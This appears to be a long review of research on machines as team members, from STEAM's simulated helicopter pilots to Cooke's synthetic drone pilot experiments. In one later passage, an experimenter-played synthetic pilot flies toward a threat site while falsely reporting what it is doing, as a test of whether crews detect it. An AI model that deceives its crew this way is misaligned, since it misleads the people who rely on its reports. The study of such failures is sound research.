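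That second way of holding the goal creates the duty to inform. If the lead driver learns that the troops have left the depot, she no longer has to want the delivery, but she still has to tell the other drivers, who would otherwise continue down a dangerous road needlessly.

A team can form a joint commitment by exchanging messages. One member requests it, and each of the others confirms or refuses. If any member refuses, the commitment does not form. A member takes on the duty to inform as soon as it requests or confirms, and it must repeat any message that fails to get through.

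Taken literally, the theory requires full mutual belief, which a team cannot reach over a radio link that sometimes loses messages. A leader who sends "go at six" cannot be sure that the message arrived until a member confirms it. That member cannot be sure that the confirmation arrived until the leader acknowledges it, and every acknowledgement needs another in turn. Practical systems therefore have to work with less than full mutual belief.

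### SharedPlans

Barbara Grosz and her colleagues developed a rival theory, SharedPlans, which relies on the intentions of individuals rather than a special joint attitude, but adds a new kind of intention. Besides intending to do something, a person can intend that a colleague, or the group, succeed in doing something. This gives the person a reason to help and to pass on information the colleague needs.

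In a full SharedPlan, the members agree on a "recipe", a set of steps that together accomplish the task. For each step, some person or subgroup has a plan. The other members must believe that this person or subgroup has a way to do the step, and must intend that the step succeed, but they don't need to know the details. For example, the pilots waiting to attack don't need to know which valley the scouts will fly along.

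Most teams have only a partial SharedPlan. The recipe may be incomplete, or nobody may have taken on one of its steps. A planning staff halfway through its work fits this description fairly well. If nobody has taken on a step, every member still intends that somebody do it, so members may volunteer or persuade someone else.

The two theories often predict the same behaviour for different reasons. For example, a scout that has finished checking the position from which its company will attack would report back under either theory. Under joint intentions, it reports because the scouting goal is achieved and it has a duty to make that mutually known. Under SharedPlans, it reports because it intends that the company attack and works out that the company cannot move forward without knowing that the position is clear.

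Joint intentions requires less reasoning, which suits a program that has to act quickly. But it only requires the scout to announce that scouting is over, not to send the enemy's coordinates, which the other pilots need to choose firing positions. Under SharedPlans, the scout can work out that it should send the coordinates too, because it considers what its colleagues need for the next step. Tambe's software combined the two theories. It used joint intentions to decide when to report, and programmers declared in advance what information the next task would need.

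### Simulated helicopter pilots

Tambe's group built software pilots for a commercial battlefield simulator that the US military used for training. *Intelligent Agents for the Synthetic Battlefield* (Hill, Chen and colleagues, 1997) describes a company of attack helicopters with a program for each pilot and another for the commander. In the simulation, the programs flew, hid behind ridges, fired missiles and evaded enemies. Human pilots specified the missions, but the company had no human members.

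Tambe (1996), in *Teamwork in Real-world, Dynamic Environments*, describes the company's performance in a three-day exercise in October 1995. Each pilot had about 1,000 rules, including fixed instructions for coordinating with the others. The pilots' individual tactics were adequate, but their teamwork broke down. When a scout crashed into a hillside, the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. Another time, the commander recognised that the mission was complete and flew home, leaving the others at the battle position.

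Programmers could add a special instruction after each failure but could not foresee the next one. Tambe therefore wrote STEAM, a set of roughly 300 general rules about teamwork. It marks some activities as belonging to the team, such as "engage the enemy", and others as belonging to one pilot, such as "hide the helicopter". Each pilot keeps a private record of the situation and a separate copy of what the team mutually believes.

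The leader starts a team activity by broadcasting a request, which the subordinates confirm in turn, so a pilot that has read its orders early can no longer fly off alone. The pilots must update the team's beliefs before they end the activity, which means the commander has to tell the others before it leaves.

Tambe also had to relax the theory for combat. The original duty to inform was unconditional, but breaking radio silence can endanger the whole company, so he required a message only when its benefit to the team outweighed its drawbacks. A company of eight helicopters should normally carry on if the enemy shoots one down, so under his version the loss of a member ends the joint commitment only if that member's role was critical or a rule agreed beforehand requires it.

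### Losing the scout

The 1995 crash shows how these pieces work together. The company has halted at a holding point, and its current team activity is "wait while the battle position is scouted". This activity has two roles: the scout flies ahead and the others wait. STEAM records that both are necessary:

team activity succeeds = scout does its part AND the others do theirs

The scout then hits the hillside. The duty to inform requires it to announce its failure, but it can no longer send messages, so the other pilots have to detect the loss themselves. A pilot that recognises that the scout's helicopter is destroyed infers that nobody is performing the scout's role, and concludes from the AND condition that the activity is impossible. If the team does not yet mutually believe this, the pilot considers broadcasting it to the members involved in the activity. If the activity involved only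 a subteam, the pilot would inform only that subteam.

The company now adopts "repair" as a team activity, which commits all the survivors to finding a solution. Each pilot compares the scout's role with its own capabilities and those of the others, and rules out any candidate whose present job is also critical. An individual can then volunteer, or a subteam's leader can volunteer its members. The volunteer announces the change to everyone and drops any tasks that conflict with the new role.

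Tambe reports that no repair was possible in the case of the lone scout. The survivors concluded together that the mission had failed and returned to base instead of continuing to wait. Reassignment did work in a related case, where the orders had not named any scouts. The pilots found a subteam capable of scouting, its leader volunteered it, and the mission continued.

Whether a pilot broadcasts a discovery depends on a short calculation. Let τ be the probability that the team doesn't already know the fact, C<sub>mt</sub> the penalty if the members fall out of step, and C<sub>c</sub> the cost of sending the message. The expected loss from silence is τ × C<sub>mt</sub>, so the pilot sends the message when

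τ × C<sub>mt</sub> > C<sub>c</sub>

STEAM rated these quantities only as "low", "medium" or "high", but invented numbers make the rule easier to follow. Suppose the burden of sending a message is 1 and there is a 10 per cent chance that the others have missed something. Missing a route marker in clear weather carries a penalty of 2, so the expected loss is 0.2 and the pilot stays silent. Missing enemy tanks on the route carries a penalty of 50, so the expected loss is 5 and the pilot sends a warning.

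Tambe compared pilots that used this rule with "cautious" pilots, which always communicated, and "reckless" pilots, which rarely did. The cautious teams sent 10 to 20 times as many messages for the same mission, and with more than six pilots the attack simulation could no longer run in real time. The reckless attack team got stuck on the way to the battle position. In a transport mission, a reckless team succeeded with one or two messages, fewer than the team using the rule sent, but the reckless team failed when Tambe made the transports arrive late.

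The STEAM pilots took part in about ten military exercises, and expert human pilots assessed them favourably. STEAM also dealt with all nine failures that Tambe listed from the earlier version, although he had designed it with them in mind. A stronger result is that all 283 of STEAM's rules carried over unchanged from the attack helicopters to transport helicopters and their escorts. Only 110 carried over to simulated football, mainly because the players often could not tell when a teammate had failed, for example in completing a pass, and general rules about teamwork are little use to a member that cannot see what its teammates are doing.

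*Toward Scalable and Proactive Multi-Agent Teams* criticised the calculation because defining the utilities for a particular task is itself a hard problem. The larger limitation for human-machine teams was that every member of STEAM's teams was a program with the same teamwork rules. A human pilot does not broadcast a coded message whenever a goal lapses, and STEAM could not produce or understand ordinary language.

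### Machines that people can observe and direct

Human factors researchers started with machines that already worked with people, often badly. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that many combinations of people and machines perform adequately only because the people adapt to an uncommunicative machine. If they are right, good results from a crew and its software don't show that the software is a good team member, because the crew may be doing the software's share of the coordination.

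They asked for observability, which means that users can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next, and directability, which means that users can easily redirect it when they see a need to. The four intent buttons in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate provided some of both.

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues developed this into a fuller specification, with funding from the US Army Research Laboratory. They began with what people need to work together. The participants make an agreement, the Basic Compact, to coordinate, pursue shared goals and repair misunderstandings. They must also maintain common ground and be able to predict and redirect each other.

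The Basic Compact is usually unspoken and needs constant renewal. It often requires someone to set aside a short-term goal for the group. As in joint intentions theory, anyone who intends to drop out must signal it. That theory describes a duty that a program can check against a rule, but people often signal their commitment indirectly, by taking turns in conversation or looking interested.

Common ground is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share. At an Army exercise, Klein and colleagues saw how much effort common ground takes. An important event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it. He had to do an aide's job and call to make sure that the information had reached the person who needed it.

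### The ten challenges

Klein and colleagues turned these requirements into ten challenges for designers. A brigade planning a river crossing with the help of a software agent can illustrate most of them.

Three challenges concern the agreement to work together. The agent must enter into a Basic Compact, which includes signalling when it cannot do its part. If it loses access to current road data, it should tell the staff instead of issuing yesterday's route. The agent must also be able to negotiate goals, for example by explaining that its schedule minimises crossing time and changing it when the commander decides that concealment matters more. Finally, its planning methods must support collaboration. A crossing plan that engineers can question and alter while the agent is still working on it meets this challenge better than a finished plan they can only accept or reject.

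Four more challenges concern how well the members understand each other:

- The agent needs an adequate model of the other participants. It should recognise that the engineers are having trouble with their bridge estimate before the estimate is overdue.
- It must be predictable, and able to predict others. A drone that keeps adapting to its operator's habits may become harder for the operator to anticipate. Klein and colleagues saw this as an ironic cost of making agents more adaptable.
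- It must make its status and intentions obvious. If a reconnaissance drone turns away from the river, the operator should be able to see that it is avoiding a radar and will return in two minutes.
- It must interpret other people's signals. A long pause before an officer approves a route may mean doubt, and an agent that registers only the approval will miss it.

One of the remaining challenges is to let people direct the agent, for instance by imposing a rule that no drone may fly over a certain village. Klein and colleagues favoured such "policies" because people can change them during operations without rewriting the software. The agent must also help manage people's attention. An autopilot on a transport aircraft can compensate for ice on a wing until it reaches its limit, and then hand a badly unbalanced aircraft to an unsuspecting crew. An alarm with a fixed threshold is a poor solution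 because it often sounds too early or too late. Finally, every team member must limit the time and effort spent on coordination. An agent that asks the logistics officer to confirm each truck separately may take more time than it saves.

These challenges fit problems that people had met in cockpits and headquarters, but the paper did not test them as a set or define what would count as meeting them. For example, it requires an agent to be "reasonably predictable" without specifying how predictable that is. Later experiments with simulated drone crews measured some of the required behaviours, especially whether a synthetic pilot sent information before its teammates had to ask.

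Klein and colleagues wrote that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the kind of Basic Compact that people make. They thought agents might eventually be team members in the way a young child or a novice can be, taking language literally and having little sense of what others need.

### Treating a computer as a teammate

People may treat a machine as a teammate long before it meets any such specification. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, gave 56 students a list of items, such as a flashlight and a quart of water, to rank by their importance for survival in a desert. Each student then discussed the items one at a time with a computer and ranked them again. The computer's ranking was only a rearrangement of the student's own, with the student's second item placed fifth, for example. Its comments on the items were the same for everyone.

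The researchers told half of the students that they and a "blue computer" formed the "blue team". They told the others that they were working as individuals with a "green computer". Within each group, half expected to receive the same evaluation as the computer, and half expected to be evaluated on their own work alone.

The team label had no significant effect on any measure, but the shared evaluation affected all of them. Students who expected a shared evaluation felt more like part of a team, rated the computer's information as better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. The F statistic tends to be around 1 when a factor has no effect. For the feeling of being in a team, it was 12.46 for the shared evaluation and 0.88 for the label.

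Nass and colleagues concluded that people respond to a computer teammate much as they do to a human one. But no student in the experiment worked with a human partner, so that comparison depends on earlier studies. The students also had a practical reason to cooperate with the computer, whatever they thought of it socially, because they and the computer would receive the same evaluation. The session lasted about 50 minutes, with nothing at stake beyond that evaluation.

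Even so, the shared evaluation made students think more highly of identical information and follow a ranking that was not based on expertise. If the same thing happens in a headquarters, officers who feel that they are on a team with a planning program may accept its output without adequate checking, a tendency known as automation bias. Their feeling of teamwork is therefore poor evidence that they should rely on the program.

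*Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, later made interdependence the central principle for designing machines that work less like tools and more like teammates. Nass and colleagues had changed only what students believed about their dependence on the computer. It is harder to arrange the work so that people and machines can actually rely on each other.

### The case against robot teammates

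In 2007 Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who had led the desert experiment, challenged the assumption that robots would succeed as teammates. They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that human teams would come to distrust and reject them. Groom set out the reasoning in more detail in *What's the Best Role for a Robot?* (2008).

Groom drew on research into human teams. Successful teammates share a goal and compatible mental models, put the group's needs before their own, know their roles, value their dependence on each other, and trust each other. All of this depends on conversation, because members have to check that they understand the goal in the same way. Groom judged that no robot had come close to holding a full conversation, and that robots had only a few simple goals, which a person always set.

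She gave the example of a robot that enters a burning building and destroys itself. A human teammate would want to survive as well as complete the task, and the others would rely on that when predicting what the person would do. They are likely to feel frustrated, even betrayed, when the robot destroys itself and leaves the team without it.

This is compatible with the 1996 experiment. Students there readily treated a computer as a teammate, but the task was short and the computer never failed. Groom was writing about dangerous work, in which members may reject a teammate once problems arise. She also warned that signs of humanness raise people's expectations, so a machine that people accept easily may disappoint them more when it fails.

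The argument is weaker where it treats the features of human teams as requirements for any team. STEAM's pilots had no sense of self, yet they shared a goal, tracked their roles and took over work from each other. Putting the group first is also a different problem for a machine with no needs of its own, because it has nothing to sacrifice, although its human colleagues then lose a familiar way of judging its commitment. Groom allowed that a robot might successfully imitate mental models if its behaviour led people to infer them. On that view, her requirement is about behaviour, which engineers can work on and experimenters can test.

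Programs built on language models now converse fluently, which removes the most obvious obstacle she named. But she thought conversation mattered because it could establish that teammates had the same goal in mind, and fluent replies don't establish that for a program and an officer. Her evidence also came mostly from human teams, so it gave good reasons to expect trouble but didn't show that real teams would reject robots.

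### Ability and standing

Most of these requirements concern what a machine can do, such as model a colleague, reveal its own status, interpret a pause or detect a lost scout. Volunteering for the scout's role without an order also takes agency. Better engineering could improve all of these without changing the machine's place in the chain of command.

A team member's standing depends partly on whether it can refuse. In the theory of joint intentions, any member can prevent a joint commitment from forming by refusing to join. Tambe's STEAM removed most of that power by having subordinates conform to the leader's choice even if they initially disagreed. Tambe left negotiation for future research. His pilots could work as a team because one of them had the authority to settle disputes.

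Directability has a similar imbalance. Klein and colleagues required it to be mutual among people, so that each participant can influence what the others do. But they challenged designers to make agents directable by people, and the policies they recommended work without the agent's cooperation. Under such a policy, an officer could impose a change on a route-planning agent, while the agent could change the officer's plan only by persuading the officer.

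To negotiate goals, an agent must be able to represent a goal, explain it and revise it. Somebody must also decide whether the agent's objections can delay a plan or are only recorded. Sycara and Lewis's category of an equal team member does not specify which.

Trust also depends partly on the machine's abilities and partly on the authority people give it. A machine can earn trust by being reliable and reporting its limits, but people must decide whether a commander may act on its estimate without a second check. None of these theories covers who should answer for a failure. If STEAM's company had abandoned a real attack, investigators might have learned from its message log which program failed to inform the others, but they would still have had to question the officers who set the mission and the engineers who wrote the rules.

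## Experiments with a synthetic pilot in a drone crew, 2010 to 2019

The theories of machine teamwork did not settle what happens when a program replaces one member of a human crew. The Synthetic Teammate project tested this with a simulated drone. From about 2010, researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory worked on a program to act as the pilot in a crew of three, and a group led by Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University studied how people worked with it. In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) wrote that they wanted to test the program as part of a team rather than as a system under supervisory control.

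The program also had a practical use in training. A crew cannot practise together if someone is missing, so organisers may have to pay an expert to fill the empty seat. Myers (2016), in *Maintaining Team Training Efficacy with Autonomous Synthetic Teammates*, proposed using a program instead. The program had to behave like a person, with human delays and mistakes, because trainees who practised with a flawless partner would learn to expect the same of teammates in the field.

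### The task

The simulation's three jobs are based on those in the Predator's ground station. The navigator plans the route, the pilot flies the aircraft, and the photographer sets up the camera and photographs targets on the ground. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and usually has 11 to 13 targets, though the hardest missions have 20. The targets lie inside restricted zones, which the aircraft must enter and leave at particular waypoints.

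A program in the pilot's seat sets the drone's speed, altitude and course by itself, but it must respect the limits that the navigator and the photographer send, and it does not plan the route. It does a meaningful part of the crew's work but has little authority, and nobody can get hurt because the flights are simulated.

For each target, the crew follows three steps that the researchers call information, negotiation and feedback. The navigator first sends the pilot the name of the next waypoint and any limits on speed and altitude. The photographer might then ask the pilot to climb above 3,000 feet to suit the camera settings, and the two agree on an altitude within the navigator's limits. Once the photographer has a good picture, she tells both colleagues so that the pilot can fly on; if she forgets, the pilot has to ask or wait.

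The researchers turned this sequence into a coordination score. If I is the time at which the navigator sends the information, N the time of the negotiation and F the time of the feedback, the score for one target is

κ = (F − I) ÷ (F − N)

If the information arrives at minute 10, the negotiation at minute 13 and the feedback at minute 15, the score is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. A score below 1 means that the pilot and the photographer negotiated before the navigator sent the information. The researchers also examined how steady the score stayed from one target to the next.

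Two other scores matter more for the results. The crew's overall score starts at 1,000 for each mission. It falls with time spent in warning or alarm states, missed targets and, most heavily, a low rate of good photographs. Target processing efficiency starts at 1,000 for each target. The crew loses one point for every second the aircraft spends within the target's radius, and 200 points for a bad or missed photograph. A crew that spends 60 seconds within the radius scores 940 with a good photograph and 740 without one.

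Crew members typed all their messages. Cooke's group had switched from voice to text partly because the program could handle text better, and partly because military command posts were using more of it. An earlier study had compared 10 human crews that typed with 10 that spoke. Recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a typed message, and the crews that typed scored lower, though not significantly. The crews in the later studies, with or without a machine, therefore coordinated over a fairly slow channel.

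### How the synthetic pilot read, flew and wrote

The program ran on ACT-R, a software framework for simulating human memory, attention and action over fractions of a second. It had 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, which made it one of the largest models of human cognition built by then.

Myers divides the program into five components. One analysed language, one kept a record of the situation, one operated the controls, and the last two decided what to say and put it into words. The language component read a message one word at a time and fitted each word into the sentence so far. If a later word did not fit, the component adjusted its interpretation without rereading. The result went into the situation record, which also held the aircraft's position, its settings and the pilot's information about the waypoints.

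The synthetic pilot imitated a human pilot down to the way people recall the alphabet. To choose a destination, it stepped through an alphabetical list of 109 waypoints with a plus button and a minus button. If the display showed BEP and the destination was BEO, the program compared the names letter by letter until it reached O and P. It then recalled the groups of letters that contained them, worked out which letter came first, and pressed minus. The groups followed the phrasing of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the tune to which many children learn the alphabet. Ordinary software would have looked up the position of each name.

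The components shared a single rule engine, and generally only one of them could use it at a time. The program therefore could not read a message and adjust the controls at once. When a component finished, it released the engine, and any other component with work to do could take it. The exception was the situation record, whose rules could run at any time. The designers accepted the conflict between reading and flying because human pilots face a similar one.

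The synthetic pilot's dialogue components used the same record to choose what to write, when, and to which crewmate. For example, if the record contained the next waypoint but no altitude limit for it, the synthetic pilot might ask the navigator for the limit.

Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, explain that the synthetic pilot was much better at identifying its own needs than those of its teammates, which it did not recognise in time, especially when something new happened. It had very little understanding of their tasks and so, by the standard of the theories of the 1990s, not much of a model of the team.

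The researchers call this the difference between pushing and pulling information. A crew member pushes information by sending it before anyone asks, and pulls it by asking for it. According to Lyons and colleagues, studies of human teams have found that members of better teams volunteer more information and ask fewer questions, yet still get what they need.

The program's English also had limits, so the crews received written instructions for addressing it. They had to write full sentences, avoid abbreviations and put everything about a waypoint into a single message. If the navigator typed "haere" for a waypoint called H-area, the pilot might read it as "here". If the navigator split a message in two, the photographer's request to climb could arrive between the two parts, and the pilot might apply the new altitude to the wrong waypoint.

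Cooke's group could have spent longer working on the program's language but wanted to move on to studying coordination. This was a sensible choice for the research, but it meant that the human crew members did much of the work of making themselves understood by the program, which a test of the whole crew's performance would not show.

### When the crew only believed that the pilot was a machine

While the synthetic pilot was still in development, the researchers ran a study without it. They recruited 23 crews of three, but hardware or software problems kept three crews from completing the experiment. In ten of the remaining 20, the researchers told the navigator and the photographer that the pilot was synthetic. The pilot was actually another participant, who sat in a separate room and did not know about the deception. Researchers call this a "Wizard of Oz" design. All 20 pilots were people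 with ordinary command of English, so in principle the two groups of crews differed only in what the navigator and the photographer believed about the pilot.

Demir and colleagues report that the crews who thought their pilot was a machine planned less and processed targets less efficiently. These crews also made more suggestions to each other, reported a lower workload and liked their pilot more. Demir and colleagues conclude that merely believing the pilot was not human made it harder for these crews to plan and to anticipate their teammates' needs.

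The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. In their earlier account of the experiment, Cooke and colleagues found almost no difference in overall scores, which averaged 256 for crews with the supposed machine and 259 for the others. The two groups sent similar numbers of messages, and in that analysis they did not differ significantly in planning or in how steady their coordination scores stayed. The harm that Demir and colleagues describe therefore appears on particular measures and in a later analysis, and the crews still did equally well over a whole mission.

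Crews with the supposedly synthetic pilot made 696 suggestions, compared with 511 in the other crews, and nearly all of them came from the navigator and the photographer. Cooke and colleagues thought that people felt more need to control a synthetic pilot. However, the effect depended on the mission and did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. It also conflicts with an early impression reported in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013), that crews ignored the supposed machine and wrote to it tersely.

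It is also uncertain what the crews believed. At the end, the researchers asked the navigators and photographers in the deceived crews whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was a human participant, and 90 per cent said yes. Cooke and colleagues suspect that the question itself gave many of them the idea. That is possible, so the answers do not show how many were deceived while they were flying.

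The two accounts also describe the comparison crews differently. According to the 2016 report, the researchers told these crews that their pilot was a person at another location. According to the 2019 article, all three members signed their consent forms together and saw each other. If they did meet, the pilot was slightly familiar to the other two members as well as human, and either fact could have helped the crew plan.

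The ratings of the pilot are the firmest result. Navigators and photographers who had heard that the pilot was synthetic agreed more strongly than the others did that it was a good team member, and were keener to work with it again. Both groups were rating randomly chosen novices. As in Nass's experiment with the desert survival task, people's opinion of a teammate depended on what they had heard about it as well as on what it did.

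### The program takes the pilot's seat

The next study used the real program. The researchers recruited 70 people for 30 crews, divided into three groups of ten crews. In one group, the synthetic pilot flew the aircraft. In another, the pilot was a human novice recruited in the same way as the other participants. In the third, a trained experimenter flew the aircraft and followed a script of well-timed questions that prompted the other crew members to share information about each target. Each crew flew five missions.

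| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Novice human pilot | Trained experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's overall score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target processing efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Quality of coordination (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

The crews with the synthetic pilot scored somewhat higher overall than the ordinary human crews (top row), though the difference was not significant. This result attracted attention, and Cooke and colleagues described it as performance comparable to that of all-human teams "under nominal conditions". The crews with the synthetic pilot did significantly worse than the ordinary human crews on target efficiency, and the crews with the experimenter did better than both on every measure in the table.

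The claim of comparable performance rests on only ten crews in each group. A statistical test on so few crews detects only large differences, so the result does not establish that the two kinds of crew were equally good. The comparison also relies on estimated scores for four missions in which the synthetic pilot stopped interacting with its crewmates, even though they were writing to it clearly and on time. The researchers treated those scores as missing and filled them in by multiple imputation, which estimates absent values from the rest of the data.

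This is reasonable for measuring how well the program flies when it is working. But the ten synthetic crews flew a total of 50 missions, so the program failed in 8 per cent of them. An air force would count those missions as failures, and would probably consider the failures the most important finding.

The synthetic pilot's own score was well below that of the human novices and varied much more, with a standard deviation of 289 points against 95. It also got worse between the first mission and the fourth, while the novices improved with practice. The synthetic crews' overall scores also fell over the five missions, and only the crews with the experimenter improved steadily.

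There is some evidence that the trouble came from working with people. The synthetic pilot had averaged 889 points, above the human average, in 120 test runs with simple software partners, but it averaged 608 with human crewmates. The two figures come from different tests, and the software partners presumably sent messages in a form the pilot could read. Still, the 281-point gap is consistent with the researchers' prediction that the program would do better independently than as a team player.

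Crews with the synthetic pilot matched the others overall, even though the program was a weaker pilot. Myers suggests that the people may have changed how they worked to compensate for some of its weaknesses. He also reports that having the program in the crew did not lower its human teammates' own performance. That is good news for training, since trainees lose nothing by practising with a machine. It is much weaker evidence that the program was a good teammate, because it may conceal the kind of adaptation that Christoffersen and Woods had warned about.

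### Who asked and who told

The synthetic crews sent the fewest updates on their own status, an average of 14.9, compared with 19.3 for the novice crews and 25.5 for crews with the experimenter. Questions about a colleague's status fell in both kinds of human crew as they gained experience, from 14.2 to 7.4 a mission for those with a novice pilot. In the synthetic crews, the number stayed between five and six. The synthetic crews also repeated requests more often than the others.

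Demir and colleagues summarise this by saying that the synthetic crews pulled more information than they pushed. The counts of these behaviours fit that description only loosely, because the synthetic crews sent far more updates than questions, and fewer of both than the human crews. A safer summary is that they talked less and did not develop the human crews' habit of telling each other things before anyone had to ask.

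Across the study, crews that pushed more information performed better and were better at handling what the researchers called roadblocks, such as a new target that appears mid-mission. The odds of overcoming a roadblock were about four times as high for the experimenter's crews as for the novice crews, and about seven times as high as for the synthetic crews. The difference between the synthetic and novice crews was not statistically significant.

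These correlations don't establish that pushing caused the better results, since a crew that is coping well has more time to send updates. The experimenter's crews are more persuasive evidence, because the researchers deliberately changed the pilot's behaviour. A pilot who asked the right question at the right moment seems to have taught the others what to send and when. Demir and colleagues call this entrainment, meaning that one member's way of communicating gradually changes everyone else's. But the experimenter was also a better pilot than the novices and would have raised the scores somewhat anyway.

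Even so, the finding is encouraging for designers. The script only specified which question to ask at which point in the sequence of information, negotiation and feedback, so a program could follow much of it without a deep understanding of teamwork. A pilot that merely waits for information may do the team considerable harm, because the people around it can become passive too.

### Measuring how predictable a crew is

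Cooke's group holds that a team's thinking takes place more in its interactions than in each member's knowledge. They therefore wanted to measure the pattern of messages regardless of their content. They chose determinism, which measures how much a crew's communication repeats itself in sequences.

The researchers first record which of the three crew members sent a message in each minute of the mission. If only the navigator and the pilot sent messages in minute 3, and the same is true of minute 9, the pattern has recurred. The researchers mark this with a point where minute 3 meets minute 9 on a grid that has the minutes of the mission along both sides. If minutes 4, 5 and 6 also match minutes 10, 11 and 12, the four points form a diagonal line of length 4. A diagonal line therefore means that the crew repeated a whole sequence, rather than the single minute marked by an isolated point.

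Determinism is the share of points that lie on diagonals:

DET = (sum of l × P(l) over lines of length l<sub>min</sub> or more) ÷ (sum of l × P(l) over all lengths)

Here l is the length of a line, P(l) is the number of lines with that length, and l<sub>min</sub> is the shortest line that counts as a diagonal, usually 2. An isolated point counts as a line of length 1. For example, a grid might have ten recurrence points, with four in one diagonal, two in another and four isolated. The top of the fraction is then 4 + 2 = 6 and the bottom is 4 + 2 + 4 = 10, so determinism is 60 per cent. Scores range from 0 for a crew that never repeats a sequence to 100 for one that repeats itself perfectly.

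In the study with the unwitting human pilot, Demir and colleagues show one successful crew of each kind. The crew that believed its pilot was a machine scored 77.6 per cent, and the crew that knew its pilot was human scored 46 per cent. Cooke and colleagues had earlier analysed the communication in the same experiment differently, using the sequence of senders and receivers, and found no significant difference in determinism between the groups.

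In the study with the real program, the example crews scored 52 per cent with the synthetic pilot, 47 with the experimenter and 34 with a novice. Demir and colleagues call these patterns rigid, "metastable" and unstable, respectively. They argue that the metastable pattern is best, because a crew needs enough routine to work smoothly and enough freedom to change when something unexpected happens.

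These experiments offer only thin evidence for the idea, though it is attractive and the researchers cite similar findings from other fields. There were only three kinds of crew, and the moderately deterministic kind had a trained pilot with a script, which could itself explain its success. It is also unclear what counts as moderate, because the less predictable crew in one study scored 46 and the well-balanced crew in the next scored 47.

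The measure also cannot distinguish orderly conversation from silence. A minute in which nobody writes matches every other such minute, so a long silence produces long diagonals. In the synthetic crew that Demir and colleagues show, all three members were silent for much of the time between minutes 30 and 35, which partly explains the crew's high determinism.

### When the machine fails, or lies

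The last of the three studies concerned what crews do when things go wrong. Twenty crews flew ten missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart. A well-trained experimenter played the synthetic pilot from another room, using the real program's limited vocabulary. The 40 participants served as navigators and photographers and had a sheet of instructions for communicating with the pilot.

The researchers introduced three kinds of trouble, each of which the crew had to overcome within a time limit:

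- In an automation failure, a display on the pilot's or the photographer's console lost information or showed it wrongly, such as the distance to the current target.
- In an autonomy failure, the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the crew needed.
- In the cyber-attack, near the end of the final mission, the pilot flew to a site that the crew knew to be a threat, while claiming to be doing something else.

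The crews improved with experience in most respects. Their overall scores and target efficiency rose, and they pushed more information and pulled less. As the missions went on, they overcame more of the automation failures but fewer of the autonomy failures. They dealt poorly with the cyber-attack.

Demir and colleagues do not explain why experience helped with one kind of failure but not the other. A broken display may be easier to recognise, because another crew member can often supply the missing number. A pilot that misunderstands a message looks much like a pilot working normally with limited English, so the crews may have learned to put up with behaviour they should have questioned. The cyber-attack was harder still, because the crew had to notice that the pilot's messages did not match the aircraft's movements, and then trust the movements over the messages.

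Two crews from the final mission show the difference. In the more successful crew, every member sent messages more often during each failure, and the crew overcame all three, including the attack. The other crew discussed the automation failure and overcame it. During the autonomy failure, its navigator sent no messages, and during the attack, its photographer either did not see what the others needed or did not notice that anything was wrong.

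Demir and colleagues conclude that more flexible crews coped better, but their own example is confusing. They describe the successful crew as the more rigid of the two, yet its determinism was lower (48 per cent against 54), which by their definition makes it more flexible. A six-point difference between two crews would be weak evidence either way.

A larger gap is the lack of a comparison group. Every crew had a supposed machine as its pilot, so the results do not show whether people would have caught a human pilot's mistakes or lies more often. Still, ten missions of practice with a synthetic teammate were not enough to make people good at noticing its failures.

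### How far the results reach

All three studies came from the same group of researchers and used the same simulated task, so they are easy to compare with each other but hard to compare with other work. Demir and colleagues describe the participants as Arizona State University students who earned $10 an hour. They trained briefly and flew together for a day or two. A military crew has far more practice, knows its own members, and works under orders. It might notice a faulty pilot sooner, but it might equally have firmer habits and less patience with a synthetic pilot that needs every message in full sentences.

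Some of the measurements were also rough. In the study with the real program, two experimenters independently rated the quality of coordination, and their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.36 (1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much better, at 0.77, when they counted particular kinds of message, so the counts of pushing and pulling deserve more confidence than the general ratings.

Only one of the three studies put a working program in the pilot's seat. In a 2019 keynote, Cooke defended the use of human stand-ins because they let questions about teaming guide the development of autonomy instead of following it. This is a fair reason, since engineers can learn what a synthetic pilot should do before they build one. But a person imitating a limited program still understands the whole task and has to remember to hide that understanding. The imitation may also leave out failures that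 nobody thought of, such as when the real program stopped responding in four missions.

*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a review by O'Neill and colleagues of 76 studies of people working with autonomous agents. Most of those studies also took place in laboratories, which limits how far their findings apply to practical use. The drone studies were therefore fairly typical in their setting, but they were an unusually demanding test because a real program flew the aircraft and conversed with its crew.

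Another question is whether a machine should imitate the person it replaces. In *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of its report on human-AI teams, the National Academies committee held that requiring AI teammates to function like equally capable humans goes against what research on teams has found. In search and rescue, for example, a dog or a drone can be an important member of the team without searching as a person would. Human-like slowness made sense for a training partner, but on a real drone mission it is hard to see why a synthetic pilot should have to stop flying to read, or recite part of the alphabet to find a waypoint.

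The committee also judged that the AI systems of the time fell well short of what an effective teammate needs, and Demir and colleagues broadly agreed about their own system. They recommended training people to work with agents and training agents in the principles of teamwork, and suggested machine learning as an alternative to hand-written rules. Research has since moved toward machine learning. Chen and colleagues list a 2024 survey by Vats and colleagues on the use of large pretrained models, including language models, in teams of people and AI agents.

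A language model would understand most of the misspellings and abbreviations that confused the ACT-R pilot, and crews would no longer need templates for their messages. But it might not infer that the photographer was waiting for a change of altitude. The unwitting human pilots in the earliest study had no trouble with English, yet according to Demir and colleagues, crews still planned less when they thought the pilot was a machine.

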